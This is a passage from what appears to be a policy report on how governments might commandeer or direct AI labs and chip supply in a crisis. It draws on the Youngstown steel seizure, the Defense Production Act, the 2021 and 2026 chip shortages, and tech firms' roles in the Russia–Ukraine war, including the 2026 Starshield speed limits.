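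Truman believed a steel strike would endanger the troops in Korea. A few hours before it was due to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Little changed inside them. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents as managers for the government, and the workers stayed on at their old wages. The companies obeyed under protest while they sued.

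Truman had other options under existing law. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 allowed courts to delay a strike for 80 days, but he thought it unfair to use this against a union that had already delayed its strike for longer than that. The requisition title of the Defense Production Act was still in force, but government lawyers considered it too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. The Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed the government to seize a plant that refused to fill certain military orders, but the companies had not refused any. So Truman relied on his constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief.

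On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue the order had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. He held that the president's authority over the armed forces as commander in chief did not extend to seizing private property at home to prevent a strike. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, stressed the scale of the emergency and argued that a president could keep production going until Congress decided what to do.

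Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended Roosevelt's seizure of a strikebound aircraft plant. In *Youngstown* he sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress had done:

- **With Congress's authorization.** The president's power is at its greatest, because it includes everything that Congress can delegate as well as what the Constitution gives the president directly.
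- **Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president can rely only on his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" and thought that the outcome would probably depend on events more than on abstract theory.
- **Against Congress's expressed or implied will.** The president's power is at its lowest, and a court can uphold the action only by finding that Congress had no authority to limit it.

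Jackson placed the steel seizure under the last heading. Congress had set procedures for taking property, and Truman had not followed them. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

A president who seized an AI lab during a Taiwan war, without a new law, would probably start with a weak legal case. Congress granted a power to requisition property in 1950, let it lapse three years later, and has since legislated in detail on priorities, loans and purchases. A court could infer that Congress did not want outright seizures. The government could reply that Congress let the power expire but did not prohibit seizures. If the court agreed, the case would fall into the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, and the urgency of the war would count for more. The government would have a much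 stronger case if the lab had refused a valid military order of the kind covered by the Selective Service Act, because that act's seizure provision is still law.

*Youngstown* may therefore be less of an obstacle than it appears. It requires the president to have Congress's backing, and in 1950 Congress took only 75 days to pass an act that included requisition powers. The ruling also came eight weeks after the seizure. The steel companies got back essentially what they had lost, but an AI lab might not. In eight weeks the government could copy a trained model and learn how to run it, and a court order returning the company's offices and computers would not undo that.

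Truman gave the mills back at once, and the workers went on strike for 53 days. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett complained that no enemy bombing could have shut so many mills for so long. After its attempt at control failed, the government in effect had to bargain for a settlement with the companies, which eventually got a larger price increase than officials had first offered.

### How a temporary law lasted

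Truman's emergency proclamation outlived the fighting by 25 years. In 1973 a Senate committee found that it was still in force, along with others from 1933, 1970 and 1971, and that the four together gave the president access to about 470 special provisions of law. During the Vietnam War, the government had used powers based on the Korean emergency. In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which in September 1978 ended the powers that depended on these proclamations.

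The Defense Production Act survived this clean-up because its main powers had never required a declared emergency. Instead, they lasted until set expiry dates, the first of which fell in 1951 and 1952. Congress has renewed provisions of the act at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Although expiry dates are meant to make legislators reconsider a power, they have usually found it easier to extend the act than to reopen it, and have sometimes attached other measures to renewals. In August 1970, Congress attached a new law on price and wage controls to an extension of the act. President Nixon used that law a year later to freeze prices across the economy, 18 years after Congress had let the Korean controls lapse. The current act cannot be used to impose price or wage controls unless Congress first approves them.

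The purposes of the act also grew. In 1950 "national defense" meant chiefly the armed forces, atomic energy and military aid to allies. The definition now covers energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space as well, and *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces two of the later additions. Congress added preparation for natural disasters and other emergencies in 1994, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003. The act's text even treats renewable energy as a defence priority, as the law professor Dan Farber (2026) points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*

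Presidents of both parties have used this breadth. Biden invoked the act for baby formula and clean energy. The Trump administration bought $400 million of preferred stock in the rare-earth miner MP Materials in July 2025, under a section of the act that does not explicitly mention buying shares. In April 2026 Trump declared natural gas capacity essential to national defence, and by October the government was spending the act's money on a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for the act's programmes in the 2027 budget, more than twice what the Congressional Research Service could trace in appropriations since 2020.

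Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that the act has gone from a tool for wartime mobilization to a general means for presidents to intervene in the economy. The examples above support this, but most involve subsidies and investments. They show that presidents can stretch the meaning of national defence when they hand out money, and few recipients will challenge that in court. A company that received an unwelcome order would have a much stronger reason to sue.

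### The expiry dates of 2025 and 2026

The act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years. The earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the whole Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush filled part of the gap with an executive order based on other laws, including the Selective Service Act, so the armed forces could still get priority for their orders.

The second lapse began when a six-year extension ran out on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute that also shut down much of the government. Since then Congress has kept the act alive through a series of short extensions:

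| Measure | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Stopgap funding law, November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Annual defence authorization act, December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law, September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

Trump signed the November measure on the 12th, ending a lapse of about six weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025). The most recent extension was part of a law that passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to Kristen Smith's summary, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). The summary lists several of the authorities that the law extended, but not this one. Section 2004 of the law, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026), replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in the Defense Production Act.

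In early December 2026, the act was within days of expiring again. Oliver Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that members of Congress expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. Congress will probably include the act, as it did in both stopgaps it passed after the 2025 lapse began, but the extension is not automatic.

A lapse in the act would remove only some of the government's powers in a Taiwan crisis. Some parts of the act have no expiry date, including those on voluntary agreements and on protection from liability. The priorities regulation also rests partly on the Selective Service Act and other older laws, which would probably let the Pentagon keep placing priority orders for military goods. Without the main act, the government would find it harder to justify priority orders for civilian purposes or an allocation of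 chips across the whole economy. Congress could restore the act in a day if its leaders agreed, but the lapses of 1990 and 2025 both lasted long enough to cause problems if repeated during a chip shortage.

### A bill to tie the powers to emergencies

In February 2026 a bipartisan group of House members introduced a fuller revision, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 7688. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 and sent it to the full House in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, and the September stopgap extended the existing act without the bill's changes.

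The bill would renew the act until 30 September 2031 and restrict the use of its priority and allocation powers to national emergencies declared by the president, natural disasters declared under the disaster relief law, and public health emergencies. At present, the president need only consider their use "necessary or appropriate" for national defence, and the bill would also delete "or appropriate".

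It is not entirely clear how much the emergency requirement would cover. The Congressional Research Service treats it as a condition for using the priority powers at all, but the bill places it in a subsection of the existing act that concerns control of "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". On a narrower reading, the government would need an emergency to ration chips throughout the economy, but not to place a rated order for a missile part. This reading fits the structure of the act better, and it would spare the Pentagon from linking hundreds of thousands of routine orders to an emergency.

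Neither reading would hold back a president for long in a war over Taiwan. Presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and usually have dozens in force, so a president could make the necessary declaration on the first day. The requirement would matter more in peacetime, if a president wanted to direct an AI company without an obvious crisis to cite.

Some of the bill's less prominent provisions could affect AI companies more. The bill would raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order to $100,000 and require companies to bring any lawsuit over the act in the federal appeals court in Washington. It would cap the government's stake in any company it invests in through the act at 15 percent of shares, so the government could not use those investment powers to buy control of a lab. A new subcommittee on emerging technology would consider how AI, semiconductors and other fields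 affect national defence.

In a long chip shortage, the most important of these provisions would be the time limit on civilian rationing. The bill would let the government control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for at most a year, plus 180 days if the president personally reported to Congress that the extension was essential. If a war destroyed or cut off Taiwan's factories, the power to ration chips would expire after about 18 months, probably before new factories could replace the lost supply, and the president would have to ask Congress for more time.

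## The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 as a test of emergency allocation

The Defense Production Act was in force throughout the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023, but the US government did not use it to ration chips. Carmakers suffered most. They cancelled chip orders when the pandemic closed their factories in the spring of 2020, and foundries sold the capacity to makers of laptops, games consoles and other electronics for people stuck at home. Car sales recovered faster than carmakers had expected, but by then other customers had booked the capacity, and chips take months to make.

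Several disruptions made the shortage worse. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to chip factories in Texas, and in March a fire damaged a plant in Japan belonging to Renesas, a major supplier of car chips. COVID-19 outbreaks then closed chip-packaging plants in Malaysia. Carmakers had little protection because they kept very small stocks and relied on parts arriving just before they needed them. They built nearly 8 million fewer vehicles in 2021 than expected, and the U.S. Department of Commerce cited analysts' estimates of more than $210 billion in lost revenue.

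### A request for data, with a threat behind it

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, first had to find out where the chips were going. Her staff spent months asking companies how they divided their supply among customers, but many refused to share business data. On 23 September 2021 her department published a questionnaire and gave companies 45 days to answer. The department asked about their stocks, backlogs, delivery times, purchasing practices and largest customers. It also asked which single change would most increase supply over the next six months, according to *Biden Puts Semiconductor Supply Chains Under Microscope* (2021), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

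Answering was voluntary, but Raimondo told the companies that she might use the Defense Production Act to compel them if they did not. She said she had told them, "I don't want to have to do anything compulsory" (Taipei Times, 2021). One aim was to find hoarders. *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (Leonard, 2021) described a plan to force companies to report their inventories and sales. The plan would have used the act's power to collect information, which Biden's 2023 reporting rule for AI developers also used and which is much milder than a priority order.

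Executives and lawmakers in Taiwan and South Korea objected. They had good commercial reasons, since a foundry's customer list and order backlog would be very useful to a competitor such as Intel, which the US government was planning to subsidize. It was also unclear how far an American law applied to the records of companies based abroad, although TSMC and Samsung both had American subsidiaries and customers to worry about.

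The companies eventually complied in part. TSMC met the 8 November deadline and said it was still protecting its customers' confidentiality. According to TechHQ's *Why the US demands sensitive data from world's top chipmakers*, TSMC's submission reportedly included a forecast of $56.6 billion in sales for the year. The Japan Times (2021) reported that South Korean chipmakers, the largest of which are Samsung and SK Hynix, had been negotiating with Washington over how much to submit, and that local media expected only partial compliance. Raimondo called the heads of the major chipmakers and said that all had promised to comply, so she did not expect to need the act. The Australian magazine WhichCar, citing Automotive News, reported that the promises did not cover sensitive customer data.

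The threat probably helped, because companies that had refused for months responded within weeks of it. But they withheld details of who was buying what, the information an official would most need to ration chips by moving supply from one buyer to another.

### What the answers revealed

More than 150 companies responded, including nearly every major chipmaker. The department published its findings in January 2022 in *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022). The median buyer's demand was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019. For the chips that buyers found hardest to get, the median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip* notes that this figure covers 160 components that companies had identified, so it does not describe chip stocks in general.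 With so little stock of these components, a two- or three-week closure at an overseas factory could shut an American plant and send its workers home.

Such low stocks make widespread hoarding by manufacturers unlikely, though the survey could have missed stockpiles held by distributors or by firms that did not answer. The department mainly blamed a lack of production capacity, because chip factories had been running at over 90 percent of capacity since the second quarter of 2020.

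Nearly all the chips in the shortest supply were old designs:

| Type of chip | Typical uses | Process generations in short supply |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | Cars, medical devices | 40 to 250 nm |
| Analog | Power management, image sensors, radio | 40 to 800 nm |
| Optoelectronic | Sensors, switches | 65 to 180 nm |

Production lines that make microcontrollers cannot make AI accelerators, so most of what the department learned about bottlenecks in 2021 would help little in a shortage of AI chips.

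### Why Washington did not ration

The administration's official position was that companies were best placed to deal with the immediate shortage by raising output, managing their supplies and redesigning products. The government's role was to bring them together and help them share information. It set up a task force on supply disruptions and an early alert system for COVID-19 closures at chip plants abroad. After a meeting at the White House, Ford and the American foundry GlobalFoundries announced a partnership, and in November 2021 General Motors announced similar arrangements with seven chip producers.

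Rationing also faced practical obstacles. Factories were nearly full, so an order to put carmakers first would have taken chips from someone else, possibly a maker of medical devices or broadband equipment, without increasing the total supply. Planners in 1951 had steered most of manufacturing by dividing up three metals, whereas officials in 2021 would have had to divide up hundreds of components that could not replace one another. Chipmakers also often did not know what their customers needed, and buyers often did not know where their chips came from.

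Much of the production was also outside American jurisdiction, so the US government turned to diplomacy. In early 2021 the United States, Germany and Japan asked Taiwan's government to help their carmakers, and TSMC said it would give car chips priority as far as its capacity allowed. It planned to make 60 percent more microcontrollers that year than in 2020. This was the closest anyone came to emergency allocation during the shortage, and a foreign company did it voluntarily, at the request of governments that could offer goodwill and future subsidies.

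The shortage faded without rationing. Demand for phones and computers fell in 2022, which freed capacity, and supplies to carmakers recovered during 2023. The choice not to ration looks sensible in hindsight, but it depended on open factories and a market that could correct itself.

### Subsidies in America, crisis powers in Europe

The Commerce Department used its findings to lobby for money. The day it published them, it issued a press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, calling for $52 billion to support American chipmaking. Congress provided roughly that amount in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, including $39 billion to build or modernize factories. Only $2 billion was reserved for older types of chip, although these were the chips in short supply. Congress was at least as concerned about competition with China and dependence on Taiwan as about the shortage.

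The CHIPS Act gave the government no new power to direct chip output. It attached conditions to grants, such as a ten-year limit on expanding advanced production in China, and created a 25 percent tax credit for chip factories. In March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to repeal the act. Congress kept it and raised the credit to 35 percent, but only for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. Much of the new capacity was unfinished in late 2026. Micron, the only company making memory wafers in the United States, was expanding in New York and Idaho, but most of its new production was years away.

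The European Union went further on emergency powers. Its Chips Act, in force since September 2023, lets the Council, which represents the member governments, declare a crisis stage for up to 12 months if the European Commission proposes it. The Commission can then demand information from chip companies, buy chips on behalf of member states, and issue priority-rated orders for sectors such as energy, health care and defence. These orders work much like American priority orders, and the price must be fair and reasonable. A firm that refuses risks a penalty of up to 1.5 percent of its average daily turnover for each working day.

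The European orders bind far fewer companies, however. The Commission can send them only to plants that have applied for a special status under the act, or to firms that agreed to accept such orders when they took public money. An AI lab would get little from them, because Europe has no factory making leading-edge accelerators. The plant that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden is for chips of 12 nm and above. The Council is not known to have declared a crisis by late 2026, although the dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia disrupted supplies to European carmakers in 2025. The orders are therefore untested. The Commission has been working on a revision of the act since 2025.

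The US government's stake in Intel also grew out of the CHIPS Act. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $5.7 billion in unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips into 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 a share. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its foundry business, which discourages Intel from selling the business most important to the government.

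The government still held the stake in 2026, and Intel remained free to choose its customers. But Congress had passed the law that funded Intel's grants as industrial support, and three years later another administration used the unpaid part of the grants to become a shareholder. If an AI company accepts emergency subsidies during a war, a later president may reopen the terms.

### The memory shortage of 2026

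A second shortage, this time of memory and caused mainly by AI, began while most of the factories meant to prevent one were still under construction. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and cars. All three moved production towards the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators need, which earns them more. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put data centres' share of world memory output in 2026 at roughly 70 percent.

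Other industries had to compete for the rest. In June 2026, groups representing carmakers, retailers, medical device makers and others warned the Treasury and Commerce departments of higher prices and disrupted supply chains, as Claims Journal's *Automakers, Retailers Warn US Memory-Chip Shortage Is Impacting Prices* (2026) reported. The same article cites a forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by 13.9 percent that year.

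The groups asked the government to help expand capacity at home and in allied countries, through trade agreements or CHIPS Act programmes. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio had gone further in April. He asked the Commerce Department to put domestic memory needs first and secure supplies for American carmakers, according to Yang, a reporter for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Taken literally, his request would require some form of allocation.

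The chip industry lobbied against government intervention. In July the trade association SEMI, whose members include all three big memory makers, urged four cabinet secretaries to avoid interventions that would "distort pricing or capacity decisions" (Deutscher, 2026, *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*). It preferred long-term supply contracts and tax breaks. SEMI's concern that price controls could discourage new factories is reasonable, but its members were also profiting from the shortage.

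New supply would not arrive quickly. SEMI expected memory capacity to grow by 19 percent a year. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, expected demand to grow by 50 to 60 percent or more in 2027. If both were right, the industry could meet only about three-quarters of demand in 2027, even if supply had matched demand in 2026. By October, manufacturers were restricting shipments. Industry sources expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for the next two or three quarters, according to *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026).

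No government is known to have allocated memory chips among users by late November 2026. Chey said in July that foreign governments had begun intervening for their own industries, and he expected them to start pressuring one another. But *South Korea's SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical* (Moon, 2026) identifies no government that had ordered a company to supply particular customers, and the intervention Chey described sounds more like lobbying. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, was pressing Samsung and SK Hynix to build memory plants in America, but those plants would take years to affect supply.

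South Korea has more direct authority over memory production than any other country, since two of the three big makers are Korean. On 23 November its science ministry met 24 local companies and the Korean subsidiaries of Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Small chip designers were finding it especially hard to get memory. The participants agreed to share more information about supply and demand, according to Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese site relaying a report in the Seoul Economic Daily. Raimondo had tried something similar five years earlier.

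Washington was willing to use the Defense Production Act for other goods. In June 2026 Trump invoked it for munitions supply chains, and in October his administration turned to it to increase fuel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes. The administration more likely held back on memory because rationing would have meant taking chips from AI data centres, which it wanted to grow, and giving them to makers of cars and phones. In this shortage, the industries with the most to gain from allocation were competing with AI developers for supply. A wartime government would face the same conflict, with weapons makers also competing against AI developers.

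### How much of this would carry over to a Taiwan war

The 2021 shortage gave officials contacts in the industry, some practice at collecting data and a better idea of where stocks were thin. It also left Europe with a legal procedure it had lacked. These preparations are useful, but they were slow to produce results. The Commerce Department published its findings four months after sending out its questionnaire, while the factories it was worried about had less than five days' supply of chips. To divide scarce accelerators at the start of a war, officials would need to know beforehand who held them and who had orders outstanding.

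AI chips should be easier to track than car chips, because a small number of large companies buy most of them. AI companies would also have more time, because a data centre can keep using the accelerators it already has, while a car plant stops when it runs out of a one-dollar microcontroller. A loss of new supply would mainly stop labs from expanding. A government that wanted more computing power for the military in the first months would therefore have to take it from existing data centres, which no government got practice at doing in either shortage.

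The bigger difference is that in 2021 the foundries in Taiwan and South Korea stayed open, and TSMC could respond when foreign governments asked for help. In a war, TSMC might be unable to ship anything, and governments could then no longer count on persuasion abroad and subsidies at home to ease the shortage until the market recovered. The two shortages show that scarcity alone, even when it costs an industry $210 billion, has not been enough to make Washington ration chips. But neither involved an urgent military need for chips, so they are weak evidence of what a president would do if there were one.

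## Governments and technology firms in the Russia–Ukraine war

Unlike the two chip shortages, Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 created an urgent military need. Ukraine's government had to protect its records, keep its computer networks running and connect its troops, and foreign technology companies could help faster than any ministry. Most of these companies were American. The United States sent weapons and intelligence but did not fight, so the war is a case of an army relying on firms subject to another country's laws.

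### Data, cyber defence and targeting software

Ukrainian law kept government data out of public clouds until a week before the invasion, when parliament changed the law. Most of the data therefore sat on servers that a missile could destroy. On the day Russia invaded, Amazon staff met Ukraine's ambassador in London to decide which records to save first. Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and Ukrainian officials filled them with property, tax and population records. By the end of 2022, about 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) had reached Amazon's data centres abroad. Microsoft helped other parts of the government move their data, and reported that an early Russian cruise missile had hit a government data centre.

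Ukraine paid very little for this. Microsoft valued its technology support at more than $400 million up to the end of 2023 and extended the free services a year at a time. Either company could have declined to continue, and both would have had to obey American sanctions or court orders. But records are easy to copy, and Ukraine could have moved them again with reasonable notice.

Microsoft was also defending Ukrainian networks. Hours before the invasion, its security staff found a new program that erased data on infected computers, which they named FoxBlade. Within three hours they had updated the company's antivirus software to detect it. Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official, asked Microsoft to share the details with the Baltic states, Poland and other European governments, and Microsoft agreed. The White House needed no legal power for this, because Microsoft had its own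 reasons to protect its customers in all those countries.

The American data-analysis company Palantir supplied Ukraine with software that combines satellite images, drone video and field reports to help officers choose targets. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, met President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in Kyiv in June 2022, and the company provided much of the software free at first. In 2023 Karp said Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, a claim that promoted the company and that outsiders couldn't check. Palantir could have withdrawn its engineers and updates, and the US government could probably have stopped the service through export controls on military technology. Delta, a battlefield map system built by Ukrainian developers, was a partial substitute.

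### Starlink in 2022

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, was much harder to replace. On 26 February 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk on Twitter for terminals, the small dishes that connect users to the satellites. Musk switched on the service that day, and the first terminals arrived two days later. Ukrainian troops soon used them to talk to one another and to send drone video to artillery crews.

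Governments and private donors helped pay for Ukraine's Starlink service, which SpaceX presented as a donation. In a September 2022 letter to the Pentagon, the company said that others had paid some or all of the cost of about 85 percent of the 20,000 terminals in Ukraine, but only about 30 percent of the cost of the connections. It asked the Pentagon to take over the funding, which would come to more than $120 million for the rest of the year. After the letter leaked, Musk said SpaceX would keep paying. The Pentagon did not yet have a contract covering the whole service, so Musk was largely free to decide where it worked.

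People still dispute how Musk used that freedom. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea to stop a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent request to activate it. Musk said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, but that he would have obeyed an order from the president. According to Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026), Musk also ordered a blackout in 2022 in areas that included Kherson and Donetsk because he was worried about Russian escalation. SpaceX has rejected an earlier report of such a shutdown. Whichever account is right, a company executive was deciding the limits of a foreign army's operations, and the US government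 had no agreed way to overrule him.

### The Pentagon becomes the customer

On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had bought Starlink services for Ukraine. It kept the price and terms secret, though Bloomberg later reported a value of $23 million for the first six months. The Pentagon later gave some Ukrainian units access to Starshield, a version of the service for military and other government users. Starshield relies on the Starlink satellites, and the Pentagon is its biggest customer, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026).

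The change suited both sides. Members of Congress had worried for years about Musk's hold over military communications, and an aide told the Associated Press that this was part of the reason for creating Starshield. Musk wrote in September 2023 that Starlink should be a civilian network, and that the government would own Starshield and the US Space Force would control it. A firm that has to decide whether to allow an ally's attack on a fleet may be glad to let a government make the decision and take the blame for it.

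Paying for Starlink did not necessarily give a government control over it. By 2025 Poland was spending about $50 million a year on the service for Ukraine, but it had no authority over SpaceX. The US government's contract gave it more influence because it regulated the company and was one of its largest customers.

In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate, the Trump administration suspended intelligence sharing and cut off Ukrainian accounts in a US government programme that distributes satellite images from the American company Maxar. Maxar confirmed that the government had made the decision. Ukraine lost access to a private firm's images because it received them through a US government contract. The accounts were restored within days.

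SpaceX also used its technical controls to help Ukraine. In early 2026, after Russian forces attached smuggled Starlink terminals to attack drones, the company worked with Fedorov's staff to block terminals that Ukraine had not registered. This showed that SpaceX could distinguish between users and cut off a chosen group across a whole front.

### The speed limits of October and November 2026

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian units began losing their Starshield connections whenever a terminal moved quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*, reports that the link failed at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. By the next day, a person in the defence ministry described a general limit of about 160 km/h. Interceptor drones must fly much faster than that to chase Russian jet-powered drones, which fly at about 400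 km/h. Some units cancelled missions, and slower strike drones were easier for Russian air defences to hit.

Ukraine's armed forces had received no warning. Zelenskyy said Ukraine had sent vehicles with Starshield terminals to other European countries for speed tests, and that the terminals worked normally there. He called the restriction "a planned operation". The tests make a general fault in the satellites or terminals unlikely, but they do not show who changed the settings.

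Washington had a possible motive. President Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries because he blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the November midterm elections. His envoys expressed frustration with the strikes to Ukrainian officials at a meeting in Miami on 9 October. According to ABC News' *Bipartisan group of senators want answers on Starlink disruptions* (2026), Zelenskyy said American officers had warned of consequences if the strikes continued, including a halt to intelligence sharing.

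The people who might have given the order all denied it or blamed someone else. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters, whose story The Straits Times carried, that Pentagon leaders had received a message to slow the service from someone inside the White House, whom they did not name. Five days later the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown and had discussed it with Trump before and after. Reuters relayed this report in *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not verify it.

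| Who gave the account | Explanation of the Starshield limits |
|---|---|
| Musk | The US military and ultimately the president decide any limits. SpaceX throttled only ordinary Starlink, because Ukraine had broken its terms of service (Ukraine denies this). |
| Trump | "I didn't do that. No, we didn't do that at all." |
| Officials speaking to Reuters | Someone in the White House sent the Pentagon a message to slow the service. |
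| Sources of the Wall Street Journal | Musk ordered it, after talking to Trump. |
| A senior source speaking to The Telegraph | Musk and Trump "were both in it". |
| Zelenskyy | The US government took the decision. |

Vice President JD Vance added to the confusion by hinting that the White House had coordinated with Musk.

Trump phoned Musk on 21 October and asked him to lift the limits on Starlink in Ukraine, according to *Trump Called Musk and Asked Him to Lift Ukraine Starlink Restrictions* (Ward and Seligman, 2026). The service was faster the next day, though some Ukrainian officials said it had not fully recovered. By the end of the month, officials in both countries said it was back to normal.

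On 12 November, after a period of normal service, Zelenskyy again reported a speed limit of 161 km/h. In *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*, Katola (2026) reports that a Ukrainian official said every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the new cap, while SpaceX insisted that "there has been no change". Senior Ukrainian officials believed that Washington was applying pressure during peace talks with Russia.

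A senior member of the Ukrainian military said that by late November the Starshield speed limits covered only Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). Another military source described very heavy losses on some missions of medium-range strike drones, including one type that can carry 200 kilograms for up to 700 kilometres. The senior source concluded that someone had made a political decision. A restriction that follows the front line is hard to explain as an accident, but it could come from a government order, a company policy, or a rule that engineers wrote against Russian drones and applied too widely.

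### What the inquiries have found

On 15 October nine senators (four Republicans and five Democrats) asked the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, to investigate whether any US official had ordered, approved or known in advance about the limits. They wrote that Ukraine's earlier terms had allowed unlimited speeds. They were also alarmed that Americans in Ukraine had failed to reach their bunkers during air raids while missile warnings were reportedly failing too.

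On 27 October, Moring declined to investigate. According to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026), his office had first referred the senators to the under secretary for policy, whose staff called the disruption a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force. Moring then gave the senators the same answer. His office said it might reconsider if new information emerged. Jeanne Shaheen, the Democrat who led the request, called the refusal concerning and pointed to the conflicting accounts from SpaceX and the administration.

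This matters beyond Ukraine because a government can change a service through a contract with secret terms. A priority order at least leaves the firm with a signed document. With a secret contract, there may be no public document, and the department can treat a decision with military consequences as contract management.

In November more than 100 members of Congress demanded an explanation and an immediate return to full service, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US Congress presses Trump and Musk over Ukraine's loss of Starshield access*. Denys Sienik, Ukraine's senior diplomat in Washington, said he had also asked the Pentagon, the White House and SpaceX, but "nobody provided answers". Vivdych (2026) reported in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* on 2 December that NATO officials could not tell who had set the limits either. By then SpaceX had told Kyiv that the cause was technical.

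The status of Ukraine's Starshield contract is also unclear. Sienik said Ukraine had a contract with the US government expiring in mid-2027 and urgently wanted talks on a new one, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 2 December that Starshield was not yet operating in Ukraine because the contracts were not final, as Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026) reports. Rubio may have meant a new or replacement agreement. If not, it is hard to see how units could have been losing a Starshield connection since October.

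By early December no inquiry had published a finding on who gave the order. We don't know who sent the message to the Pentagon, if there was one, or whether a SpaceX engineer or a Space Force officer changed the settings. We also don't know whether the October and November limits had the same cause.

### Ukraine's own arrangements

Ukraine has tried to depend less on any one supplier. In April 2023 the government set up Brave1, a body that connects military units with companies developing drones, electronic warfare equipment and AI. It gives small grants, arranges tests with troops and helps companies get their products officially approved. The companies stay private and compete for orders.

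In 2025 Brave1 opened an online market where units can choose their equipment. They pay partly with points, which they earn by uploading video of confirmed hits on Russian targets. The state therefore learns which products work and collects a great deal of footage that developers can use to train AI. The government still decides what to buy and who may see the data, while engineers decide what to build.

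Battlefield data may be Ukraine's strongest source of leverage with foreign AI companies, because hardly anyone else has so much recent video of tanks, soldiers and drones in combat. In January 2026 the government opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure system in which approved developers can train models on this material instead of receiving a copy. The first data sets showed aerial targets such as Russia's Shahed attack drones. Fedorov, who had just become defence minister, also planned to let allied countries train their models on Ukrainian data.

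The Dataroom runs on Palantir's software, so Ukraine still depends on American firms. But this relationship is more equal than the one with SpaceX, because Ukraine can refuse access to the data just as Palantir can stop supporting the software. After the October restrictions, Ukraine's defence ministry began exploring its own satellite network with the Finnish companies Iceye and Nokia, though replacing thousands of satellites would take years.

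### Russia and the sale of Yandex

The Russian state keeps a much tighter hold on its technology companies. Yandex ran the country's most popular search engine, as well as taxi, delivery and cloud computing services. Its parent company was Dutch and had many Western shareholders, but the Kremlin had secured some control even before the war. In 2019 Yandex eased official worries about foreign ownership by creating a foundation that could block the sale of large shareholdings or important technology.

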